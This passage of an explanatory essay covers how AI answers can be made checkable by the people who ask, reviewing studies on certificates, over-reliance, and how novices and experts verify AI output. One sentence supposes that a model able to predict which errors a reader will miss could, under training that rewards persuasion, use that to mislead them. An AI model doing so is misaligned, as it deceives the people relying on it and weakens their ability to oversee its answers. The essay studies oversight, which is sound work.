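# Designing AI answers so that the person asking can check them

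## What it takes for a person to check an AI answer

People ask AI models questions that they cannot easily answer themselves, so they often cannot easily tell whether the answer is right. Researchers in human–computer interaction study how people use AI advice and when an explanation helps them catch a mistake. Researchers in AI safety work on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. Both groups face the question of what a model should add to an answer so that the person who asked can find out whether it is correct.

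In an invented example, a shop cuts the price of a lamp at the start of week 14 of a 26-week period. Average weekly sales were 200 in weeks 1–13 and 230 in weeks 14–26, and an AI assistant says that the cut raised sales by 15%. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion does not follow, because two of the later weeks were holiday weeks with 400 sales each. The later weeks add up to 2,990 sales. Without the 800 holiday sales, 2,190 remain over eleven weeks, an average of about 199, which is no higher than before the cut.

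Suppose a shop owner who does not program and a data analyst both ask about the lamp. The owner can look up the weekly sales, confirm both averages with a calculator and, most importantly, remember when the holidays fell. If the owner had a list of the later weeks with the two odd ones marked, they could cross those out and redo the average in a few minutes. A script that fits a statistical model with a holiday term would be useless to them. The analyst could run that script, change it, and ask whether eleven weeks are enough to conclude anything. But the analyst may not know when this shop's holidays fell, and without that knowledge could not tell whether the holidays or the price cut caused the two high weeks.

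*Checking*, or verification, means finding out whether a given answer is correct, as opposed to working out the answer oneself. An answer is *checkable for a user* if this user, with their knowledge, tools and time, can reliably accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The user must be able to do both, because an owner who distrusts everything the assistant writes will never accept an error, but has not checked anything. The *cost of checking* is the time, effort and money it takes. A *certificate* is something supplied with an answer so that checking it takes much less time, effort or money than finding it. An *intermediate claim* is a statement on the way to the final answer that a reader can check by itself, such as "the later weeks average 230". *Over-reliance* means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who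 accepts a wrong AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms.

Solving a problem again is often a poor way to check an AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was more accurate than people by an average of 19 percentage points across nine datasets, and the best ways of combining the two added about 0.3 points to the accuracy of the AI alone. A person who checked that AI by solving the problems themselves would often reject correct answers. Researchers in scalable oversight therefore look for help that makes judging an answer easier than solving the problem. For instance, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments that showed people different parts of an AI assistant's output while they checked facts, to find out which parts helped.

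### When an explanation helps

Researchers call it *complementary performance* when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (by 0.64 on Hedges' g, which measures differences in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

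Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show that when the AI is the more accurate partner and the person changes nothing where the two agree, the team beats the AI only if the person is right more often than wrong when overruling it. This is because each overruling either gains or loses the team one correct decision. In one of seven clinical datasets, radiologists classifying knee scans kept their own reading over the AI's 440 times. They were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, and the team was 77% accurate, compared with 80% for the AI alone. Teams were more accurate than both the person and the AI in three of the seven datasets.

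To overrule an AI correctly, a person has to tell its wrong answers from its right ones case by case. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation.

Fok and Weld's main illustration is a maze. If an AI reports only that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, a person must either take its word or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow the line and look for walls, and the effort grows only with the length of the path. Fok and Weld compare this with graph colouring, a classic computer science problem in which some dots are joined by lines and every dot must be given one of three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Finding such a colouring for a large graph can take a very long time, but checking a finished one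 only requires looking at each line once. The drawn path and the finished colouring are both certificates.

A certificate may be able to confirm an answer but not refute it. If a drawn path runs through a wall, that path is bad, but a legal one may still exist. The certificate also has to match the question. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the path to the recommended exit would help little, while drawing the shortest path to each of the three would help. Even that seems somewhat optimistic, since the reader would have to trust that each drawn path is the shortest to its exit. The assistant's answer about the lamp has a similar gap, because it offers one cause for the rise in sales and nothing to compare it with.

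As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanations did not produce complementary performance. In three more, the person and the AI together did outperform either alone, but they also did so when the person saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. The last five are clear successes: trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. Fok and Weld judge that only the explanations in these five let people check the AI's answer. Most of the failures used *feature importance*, which shows the inputs that most influenced the AI's prediction.

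This split may be too clean, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations enabled checking, and the line is not always obvious. Multiple-choice questions about long texts appear on both sides, since written arguments failed in one study and interactive explanations succeeded in another. Most of the tasks where explanations succeeded also have definite answers that a person can look up or trace, so the type of task may partly explain the results.

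*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) suggests that explanations can help in a second way. It reanalyzed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled, identifying those that told participants the right answer after each case. Teams given explanations but no such feedback did worse than the better partner (−0.31 on the same scale). For teams given both, the estimate was positive (0.30), but its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and it rests on only 24 results. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so the link is a correlation. If the link is real, feedback on many cases can teach people when an AI tends to fail, even if they cannot check any single answer, but someone who asks a single question about a lamp gets no such practice.

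Even a good certificate requires some knowledge from the reader. Almost everyone knows that a path may not cross a wall. For harder cases Fok and Weld borrow from the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos, who studied when one member of a group can convince the others of a correct answer. They named four conditions:

- The group shares a system of words or mathematics.
- It has enough information for a solution.
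- Those who could not solve the problem know enough to recognise a solution.
- The person with the answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

In the lamp example, a page of regression output doesn't meet the third condition for the owner, and the second condition isn't met for the analyst if the holiday calendar is missing. For some questions, nobody can meet the conditions. For example, no explanation can settle today whether a defendant will reoffend, because that depends partly on future events.

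### Checking the answer and understanding the model

Much research on explainable AI aims instead to show how the model reached its answer. An explanation that does this accurately is *faithful*. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps a person check the answer. The full list of weights in a large linear model faithfully explains its predictions, but nobody could use it to check whether a prediction is right. Conversely, a model might guess that a maze has a way through and find the path only afterwards. If it gave the path as its explanation, the path would misrepresent how it reached the answer but would still prove the answer right.

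Highlighting part of a text can let the reader check an AI's answer, or it can only show what influenced the answer. If asked where Albert Einstein was born, an AI might highlight the words "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, which is enough to confirm the answer. If asked whether a film review is positive, it might highlight the praise for the special effects that influenced its prediction. The reader would still have to read the rest of the review to check the answer, because the review may go on to call the film terrible.

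Faithful explanations sometimes expose an error. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because models often err for plausible reasons. A model can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, which the person may then wrongly reject. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations are useful for other purposes, such as debugging or auditing a model.

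A person who finds that an AI's answer is wrong must still work out the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into a thousand classes, one of them 80% accurate alone and the other 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but both people can always tell when it is right. Each accepts the AI's correct answers and classifies the remaining images unaided. The first reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% accuracy, and the second reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Likewise, the shop owner may discover that the 15% figure is unsupported and still not know what the price cut did, while the analyst could estimate its effect.

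### What a check costs

People who can check an answer do not always do so. In the experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants with high trust in chatbots accepted answers without checking them, even though they had fact-checking tools available. Some checked information by asking the same chatbot that had provided it.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a choice and not as a fixed weakness of human thinking. On their account, people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain from getting it right. In a simplified form that is not theirs, a check is worth making when

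*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* the loss that catching it would avoid, and *c* the cost of checking. If the owner puts *p* at 0.2, *d* at 0.9 and *L* at $300, the check is worth up to $54 of the owner's time. If the only check on offer is a script that the owner cannot read, *d* is close to zero and the check is worth almost nothing, however much is at stake.

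Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The mazes measured 10 × 10 (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 squares (hard). After a practice phase, participants in the easy and medium conditions worked through thirty mazes without feedback, six of them with wrong suggestions, while those in the hard condition did fifteen.

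| Comparison | Mazes | Difference in over-reliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium mazes minus easy mazes, suggestion only | Easy and medium | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Suggestion only minus highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Suggestion only minus highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Suggestion only minus highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Path in words minus highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
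| Path in words minus highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 1 cent minus bonus of 50 cents per correct maze | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The differences are in the statistical model's units, not percentage points, and a positive number means more over-reliance in the condition named first. The highlighted path made a clear difference only in the hard mazes, where it saved the most work. The same information in words ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation at all. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version ever accepted a wrong suggestion. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get the path. They gave up about 17 credits more for it in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for one in words.

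These results support the idea that people check more when checking takes little effort and an error matters to them. But the setting was unusually favourable to checking, because the stakes were low, the task needed no expertise, and every wrong suggestion had a visible flaw, a line that crossed a wall. A fluent paragraph defending a wrong answer has no such visible flaw.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test with ordinary text. They asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI had extracted from science news articles, and made 30% of the facts wrong. Participants who had the full article took 45.8 seconds per correct judgement, those who had three retrieved passages took 33.0, and those who had an AI-written explanation took 25.4. Since 70% of the facts were right, a well-informed group would have accepted about that share. The article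 group accepted 71.5%, the passage group 64.7% and the explanation group 86.5%. The explanation group also missed more of the errors, so part of the time they saved on each answer came from checking less.

### Explanations that raise confidence without informing

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o to multiple-choice exam questions or trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

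The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.746 and 0.781, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.589 and 0.602. The internal probabilities thus contained information about likely errors that the explanations mostly did not convey.

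Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind only stated the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, the AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence ("I am not sure", "I am sure"), people's judgements of the answers improved, but their own answers to the exam questions did not, because they lacked the knowledge to do better than the model.

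The three models are now old, and the participants had little to go on besides the text. Those with trivia questions were told not to look anything up. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who have tools and records in front of them, but some about readers who have only the explanation, as many people do when they get an AI answer.

Explanations did not increase over-reliance in the fact-checking study reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where participants could also open two passages of evidence. They often used the passages to spot explanations that were persuasive but wrong. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes cues that make verification easier from cues that make an answer look more authoritative or complete, which fits most of these results. An explanation meant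 to help people check an answer can easily end up making it look more authoritative instead. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a score for this difference called balanced verifiability, and some researchers train for it in prover–verifier games, where one model writes solutions and a usually weaker one judges them.

### One answer for everybody, or one fitted to the asker

Should an assistant, then, give everybody the same answer, or fit the answer to what the person asking can check?

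Checks should be fitted to the person asking, because a check that one person can run may be impossible for another. According to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), people who lack expertise in a task tend to rely more on AI advice, especially as the task becomes more complex. The people least able to catch an error are then the most likely to accept it. Putting every possible check into every answer would not solve this. It would make the useful one harder to find, and the results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the extra length might by itself make readers more confident.

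However, the best certificates need little fitting to the reader. A drawn path serves nearly anyone, and a list of the 26 weekly figures with the holidays marked would serve both the owner and the analyst. A common answer is also easier to pass on, because the owner can forward it to the analyst and both will see the same thing. Fitting an answer to a person requires a guess about them, and asking them about themselves may not be enough. Steyvers and colleagues found no evidence that participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic higher were better at judging the model's answers on it. A model that can predict what a reader is able to check can also predict which errors that reader will miss, and training that rewards it for convincing people could push it to use those predictions to mislead them.

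The two positions differ less than they seem to if everyone gets the same conclusion and only the way to check it varies. The owner and the analyst would both read that the rise disappears without the two holiday weeks. The owner would get eleven numbers to average, and the analyst would get the weekly data and a script. The assistant would still have to know, or find out, which of them was asking.

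## How novices and experts check AI answers

An assistant's designers need to know what people already do with an answer in order to design checks that suit the person asking. The shop owner and the data analyst might both say they would check the claim about the lamp, but then do very different things, or nothing.

### How often people check

The share of people who say they check AI answers depends heavily on how researchers ask. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, most of them in Germany or Switzerland, using mainly open-ended questions about ChatGPT. Of those who used ChatGPT, 38% said they always verify its answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked 1,000 American chatbot users how often they took each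 of seven steps, such as looking for more information online or reviewing the AI's sources. Only 14 always verified answers, and 39 never did. People probably exaggerate less when asked about particular steps. Some of those who told Ryser and colleagues that they always check also admitted to relying on AI-written summaries without checking them.

Chat logs avoid this problem, but they don't show what people did outside the chat. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify what users wrote after 368,644 chatbot replies that contained something checkable. Users questioned or disputed the reply in 28.7% of cases. Someone who looked up the answer elsewhere and found it correct would count as having accepted it without checking. Typing "Are you sure?" would count as checking, although it only sends the question back to the system that made the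 claim.

More checking doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) gave people both web search and a chatbot. Those who used only the chatbot for a task hardly checked anything, but people who checked in some way were not significantly more likely to get the right answer.

Ryser and colleagues found that people decide whether to check an answer by considering how serious a mistake would be for them, whether they know the subject, and whether the answer seems odd. This roughly fits the previous section's rule for when an answer is worth checking. The stakes are *L*, and people estimate *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong, by how odd it seems. That estimate is the weak point, because someone who doesn't know a subject will find fewer things odd and may see no reason to check an answer that an expert would doubt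 at once.

### What prompts a check, and how it fails

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, saw this when they watched 16 academics use chatbots for their own research. Each spent half an hour on a task they had already planned, such as finding literature or summarising a paper, while thinking aloud.

The academics often began to check when an answer clashed with something they knew. One became suspicious after noticing that the chatbot had merged two items from a list in a paper. Researchers new to a topic often did not check at all. One said they had never heard of a method mentioned in an answer, and concluded that it was probably useful.

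Participants with relevant knowledge did not always check the answers, sometimes for good reason. Six participants noticed inaccuracies but ignored them. One saw that the chatbot had written "GPT-4" where the paper had used a variant of that model, but the difference did not matter for their purpose. Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own writing. This saves effort if they never use most of the material, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that people may never get around to checking, or may already believe the claim by the time they do.

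One successful check could also make people stop checking too early. One participant doubted a quotation, found it in two separate sentences of the source, and then accepted the next two quotations without checking them.

When the academics did check, they mostly went back to the original sources. They searched for papers in Google Scholar, looked up authors and judged the reputation of journals. These are skills that most chatbot users lack, and the checks still went wrong in several ways:

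- One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, because the paper only wrote of "mind perception".
- Another asked a chatbot three times for sources on a new research area and received invented references in a convincing academic format.
- A third rejected a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

Several were also misled by answers that opened by paraphrasing their question. These answers seemed relevant until they read further or opened the sources. Some then reread their own prompts, assuming the mistake was theirs.

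### Checking the procedure and checking the data

Readers can inspect more in a data analysis than in a paragraph of text. For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) built an interface that showed an AI's plain-language explanation, its code, and the data before, during and after the analysis. They asked 22 professionals at a software company to decide whether the AI had answered a question correctly. More than half had at most basic programming skills.

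In 41 of the 52 checks, the analysts began with the procedure, trying to understand what the AI had done. In 17 of the 31 cases where they had noticed a possible problem but not yet confirmed an error, they turned to the data and asked whether the numbers made sense.

One task shows why they needed both. The AI was asked for the five best-rated Nivea products and left out everything sold under the brand name "Nivea Men". The code was a reasonable way to find products whose brand was "Nivea", so someone who read only the code might not have objected. One analyst suspected the omission, filtered the original table and looked at individual products. The lamp example has the same kind of fault, which shows only in the weekly figures.

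Reading the procedure first can also make a wrong result look right. Another task was to find how many items bought in November had been returned. The AI counted every returned unit, although the question was about distinct products. One analyst went through the original data but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should be. The AI's result matched that expectation, and the analyst accepted it, but the match proved little because the expectation was based on the AI's own account.

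The analysts' backgrounds affected which parts of the answer they checked. A software engineer wanted to read the code. Several people used to large datasets, including one with a background in finance, focused on the tables. One analyst who did not know Python, the language of the code, checked it by working out how to do the task in SQL, a language for querying databases, and comparing those steps with the AI's explanation and the comments in its code. Others who could not follow the code felt less confident, and some relied on the plain-language explanation instead.

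Analysts noticed no problem in 18 of the 52 analyses they checked, although only 13 were free of errors. The conditions favored catching errors, because Gu and colleagues had begun each session with a faulty example to put people on their guard.

### What researchers do with AI-written code

Outside the laboratory, people tend to check AI answers less thoroughly. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) collected 527 written accounts from researchers who program, most of them at American universities. Each account described one recent task and how the researcher had decided whether the AI's output was acceptable. The team could classify 506 of the accounts, many of which mentioned more than one method of checking.

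| Method of checking | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Run the code | 52.8% |
| Inspect the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Look at a plot | 16.2% |
| Use own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consult documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Compare with a known result | 7.5% |
| Ask the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Run automated tests | 2.8% |
| Ask another person to review it | 2.0% |
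| Do the calculation by hand | 1.2% |
| Ask a different AI | 0.4% |

Running code often shows little more than that it doesn't crash. A script that averages the lamp's sales before and after the price cut would run without crashing and report a 15% rise.

How much this matters depends on the task. A researcher who asks for thicker lines on a graph can check the result by looking at it, and 56 of the 100 accounts about plots mentioned doing so. Fixes to code are harder to judge. In 31 of the 88 accounts about debugging, running the code was the only check. O'Brien and colleagues could not tell whether these researchers had made harmless repairs or had changed the code until the error message went away.

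O'Brien and colleagues argue that the useful distinction is whether a check brings in evidence from outside the exchange with the AI. A hand calculation or a colleague's review does this, but inspecting the output or asking the AI to explain itself does not. Some researchers brought in outside evidence fairly informally. For example, one made two small data files whose correct results were easy to work out, and ran the AI's code on them.

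Researchers who reported a given checking method had been programming for about as long as those who did not. Their confidence in their own checks rose a little with experience (a correlation of 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but O'Brien and colleagues found no link between that confidence and the methods researchers reported. Researchers who used more methods were not noticeably more confident either (0.05). Confidence in the check correlated more strongly with confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and in one's ability to do the task alone (0.30).

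The accounts are too short to show whether people felt sure of their checks mainly because they already trusted the tool, which would be worrying. Someone who wrote "I ran it" may also have compared the results with what they expected. The figures are from July and August 2025, when most of these researchers used chatbots and not yet agents that write and run whole analyses by themselves.

### An error that looks like success

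In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company use a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Everyone had 30 minutes and used the same agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task came from a real hiring assessment for data scientists, and the company had allowed applicants several days for it.

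The instructions included a note that the data did not record who had left. Anyone training a model had to invent a substitute for this information. When Ma and colleagues simply gave the instructions to an agent, it built the substitute from the same variables it then used to make predictions. This error is a form of *label leakage*, in which a model's inputs already contain the answer it is supposed to predict.

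As an invented example, suppose the agent counts an employee as having left if they spend fewer than five hours a week in meetings and send fewer than twenty emails. It then trains a model on data that include meeting hours and email counts. The model only has to learn the rule, which is easy, so its accuracy will be very high.

Let *x* be an employee's recorded data and *z* whether that person really left. The agent makes up a label *y* = *g*(*x*), and the model makes a prediction *m*(*x*). The reported accuracy is the share of employees for whom *m*(*x*) = *g*(*x*). The company wants to know how often *m*(*x*) = *z*, but nobody can calculate that, because the data do not contain *z*. Testing the model on cases it has not seen, the usual guard against false success, doesn't help here, because the same rule *g* also produced the labels of those cases.

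The finished notebook, a document that combines code, results and text, looks excellent. The code runs, the charts are in place and the accuracy is above 90%, so most of the common checks in the table above would find nothing wrong. To catch the error, a person has to ask how the notebook determined who left, or why human decisions were so easy to predict.

Of the 20 notebooks, 15 contained a trained model, and 11 of those had label leakage. None of the 11 participants who made them noticed. Two participants asked the agent to check its own work and ended up with complete notebooks, but neither found the leakage. One of them asked only whether the prototype included everything the instructions required, which is a check for missing parts rather than mistakes.

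### Finishing the task and understanding it

Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on their own ratings of their data science skills. Experts more often explored the data first, split the task into parts and told the agent which method to use. Novices more often pasted in the instructions, let the agent decide and skimmed the result. Only four participants, all experts, challenged the agent's work when they reviewed it.

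Afterwards, Ma and colleagues asked participants how their model worked, what its label was and whether it had a leakage problem. Experts earned 51% of the available points, and novices earned 22%. Novices' notebooks were more complete, by about 15 percentage points. Experts scored only slightly higher than novices on a separate measure of whether the analysis was valid, 59% to 50%.

Expertise did not guarantee understanding. Three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who had divided the work among three more agents and ran out of time before reading their output.

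People who made more of the decisions themselves understood the work better (a rank correlation of 0.73) but finished less of it (−0.59). Two designers handed in complete notebooks but could answer none of the questions about them. A data scientist who answered every question correctly had completed only an eighth of the required work. The size of this trade-off probably depends heavily on the half-hour time limit, since some participants might have both finished and understood the work if they had had several days.

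Reading the agent's output was not enough without the knowledge to question it. Two novices read it closely, though one admitted being unable to pick out any problems. The pair's notebooks scored 38% for validity. Participants who had trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results (0.68), but their notebooks were no better. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar link between people's trust in the tool and their confidence in their own checks.

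In a further exercise, participants looked for planted flaws in another analysis without using AI. Most found flaws that were visible in the text itself. For example, 70% objected that the analysis had left out everyone who did not use the product under study. The analysis also reported correlations very close to zero, such as −0.005, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean. Nobody pointed out that there was effectively no correlation, which they would have had to notice by comparing the explanation with the number.

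### How much experience matters

O'Brien and colleagues found almost no difference between experienced and inexperienced programmers, while Ma and colleagues found a large one. The results differ partly because the two studies measured different things. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, "ran the code" would cover both a novice who waits for an error message and an expert who runs it on a case with a known answer, and the researchers could not tell whether either had caught a mistake. Ma and colleagues could see what people did and inspect the result.

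The participants also differed. Everyone in the survey was a researcher who programs, with a median of six years' experience. Each chose an example from their own work, so even the least experienced probably knew what their data meant and roughly what the result should look like. The attrition task was new to everyone who did it, and some of the designers had almost no background in data science.

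But the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Among people who trained a model, four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices had label leakage, a small difference in so small a group. Experts and novices differed more clearly in how they worked and what they understood, though this evidence also comes from only 20 people at one company. So experience may change how people work with an AI more than it changes how many errors they catch in half an hour.

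*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2026) studied 36 students in a graduate course who used an AI assistant for data analysis. Students with more technical experience did better when they had plenty of time, but that advantage may have disappeared under a tight time limit. The study measured the quality of their assignments, not their skill at checking, but it gives some support to the idea that an expert who has no time to use their knowledge may be little better off than a novice.

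Time pressure also affects people who know how to check answers. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, one chatbot user said they would probably skip the sources if they were in a rush. A researcher surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues admitted reading less of the code as a project grew longer and more complicated.

"Expert" and "novice" are too crude for deciding what to add to an answer. The shop owner is an expert on the shop but a novice in statistics, and many non-programmers who have to judge a data analysis are in a similar position. The table below therefore separates knowledge of the field from knowledge of the method. It is a judgement based on the studies above, as no experiment has compared these four kinds of user directly. The last row can apply to anyone, whatever they know.

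| User | Checks open to them | Errors they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the field but not the method, like the shop owner | Compare the result with events and records they know; question definitions, such as who counts as having left; recalculate a few simple figures | Faults in code or statistics, such as label leakage |
| Knows the method but not the field, like the data analyst | Read and run the code; trace how each variable was made; try data with a known answer | Missing facts about the subject, such as the dates of holidays or a second brand name |
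| Knows neither | Look up a definite fact in a source they can judge; redo simple arithmetic; ask someone who knows the subject | Almost any error that sounds plausible |
| Has no time | Make one short check of the claim that matters most; put off relying on the answer | Errors that show up only when someone compares a claim with its evidence |

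## Estimating what a particular user can check

To choose a check for someone, an assistant needs to estimate how likely that person is to catch an error with each check it could offer. It does not need to know whether they are an expert in general. This likelihood is the *d* in the rule for when a check is worth making, and it depends on both the person and the check.

An example with invented numbers shows the value of knowing who is asking. Suppose the owner and the analyst are equally likely to ask. The owner would catch an error 90% of the time with the list and never with the script, while the analyst would catch it 60% of the time with the list and 90% with the script. If the answer has a 20% chance of being wrong and a missed error costs $300, giving everyone the list saves $45 on average (0.2 × 0.75 × $300), and giving everyone the script saves $27. Giving each person the right one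 saves $54, which is $9 more than giving everyone the list. Finding out who is asking is therefore worth up to $9, enough to justify a one-line question but probably not a half-hour test.

### Asking, and trying a small check

The easiest method is to ask the user. Answering a question takes a few seconds, but an assistant that asked one before every answer would soon become tiresome. The bigger problem is that people's ratings of their own knowledge may be a poor guide to how well they judge answers, as Steyvers and colleagues found. Questions about concrete things are probably safer, because most people know whether they have the weekly sales figures or can run a Python script. But someone who can run a script may not know whether it does the right calculation.

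A short trial check samples what a person can do, instead of relying only on their opinion of themselves. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) used both kinds of information to sort participants into basic, intermediate and fluent groups by how well they understood French. It asked participants about their French and gave them four tasks in which they rated the quality of a translation from 1 to 6, then compared their ratings with an automatic quality score.

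An assistant could do something similar by showing the user a few small claims, some right and some wrong, and seeing which ones the user accepts. It should warn the user that some are wrong on purpose.

Four claims are too few, however, to reliably distinguish someone who can judge them from someone who is guessing. A guesser will judge all four correctly one time in sixteen, but someone who is right about 80% of such claims will do so only 41% of the time. If three out of four is enough to pass, the good judge passes 82% of the time and the guesser 31%. Using more claims would separate them better but take longer. The extra time could be worthwhile for a radiologist who will review thousands of AI readings, but not for someone with one question about a lamp.

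### Guessing from a person's role and wording

Companies often already know a user's job, so they can adapt answers without asking. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Siyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with an AI assistant that answers questions about a platform for managing customer data. "Passive" means that the system adapts by itself and the user has little say in how it does so.

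Participants stated their role and their experience with the platform. Siyan and colleagues had asked experts what a typical person in each role would know about each part of the platform, since someone can be an expert in one part and a novice in another. For each question, the system identified the relevant part and looked up the person's probable level. It gave novices plainer, more detailed explanations, with step-by-step directions and sometimes tables. Experts got shorter, more technical answers, and intermediate users got answers in between.

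Sixteen users of the platform took two ten-minute tests, each with eight questions from certification exams. They used the ordinary assistant for one test and the adapted assistant for the other. Three experts finished without help, which left 13 people to analyse. The scores count only the questions on which a person consulted the assistant.

| Group | People | Ordinary assistant | Adapted assistant |
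|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5 | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Intermediate users | 4 | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Experts | 4 | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| Everyone | 13 | 58.1% | 62.0% |

These differences amount to only a few questions. Four intermediate users answered at most 32 questions per test, so a fall of five points is fewer than two questions. The overall gain is about four questions out of at most 104, and weighting the three groups by size reduces it to 2.9 points. One person doing unusually well could account for much of it. The study cannot show that adaptation helps, or that it harms intermediate users. It also measured exam scores rather than checking, so a participant who copied a correct answer scored as well as one who had verified it.

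Participants rated the adapted assistant somewhat more helpful (3.08 against 2.84 out of 5) but slightly harder to understand, perhaps because novices had to read longer answers under a time limit. Four of the novices later compared pairs of answers without a time limit, and found the adapted one easier to understand in 86% of the comparisons. If that holds more widely, an assistant would need to know how much time someone has as well as what they know, and it can't infer the time from a job title. Siyan and colleagues also point out that two people with the same role and experience may know quite different things.

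Siyan and colleagues had hoped to replace the stated role with clues from how people write. In 1,198 earlier questions to the assistant, experts wrote longer sentences than intermediate users (11.0 words against 9.7) and used nearly twice as many of the platform's technical terms. A language model also rated the experts' questions as more expert. None of the questions came from novices, so the team assumed that novices would write even shorter and plainer ones.

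The opposite happened in the exam study. Novices' questions were about twice as long as experts' (20.1 against 10.8 on the length measure) and contained more jargon (1.97 terms against 1.22), and the language model rated the novices as more expert. The novices had kept close to the wording of the exam questions, often copying them despite instructions not to. A system that inferred expertise from wording could have classified them as experts and given them short answers full of jargon.

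People are especially tempted to copy in an exam, but they also paste in error messages, letters from their doctor and emails from their accountant. The shop owner might copy "seasonally adjusted uplift" from their sales software, while the analyst might type "did the price cut work?"

### Learning from what people do

A user's past behaviour is harder to misread than their vocabulary if the assistant can see the outcomes. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, built a system that learned which explanations to show each person based on how well that person performed after seeing them.

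The experiment used Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question starts with obscure clues and ends with easy ones. Players can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. In this version, every player also saw an AI's current best guess and had to decide whether to trust it. The system could add a list of alternative guesses, similar earlier questions as evidence, highlighted words, or a suggestion to answer now or wait. It could turn these on or off in twenty combinations.

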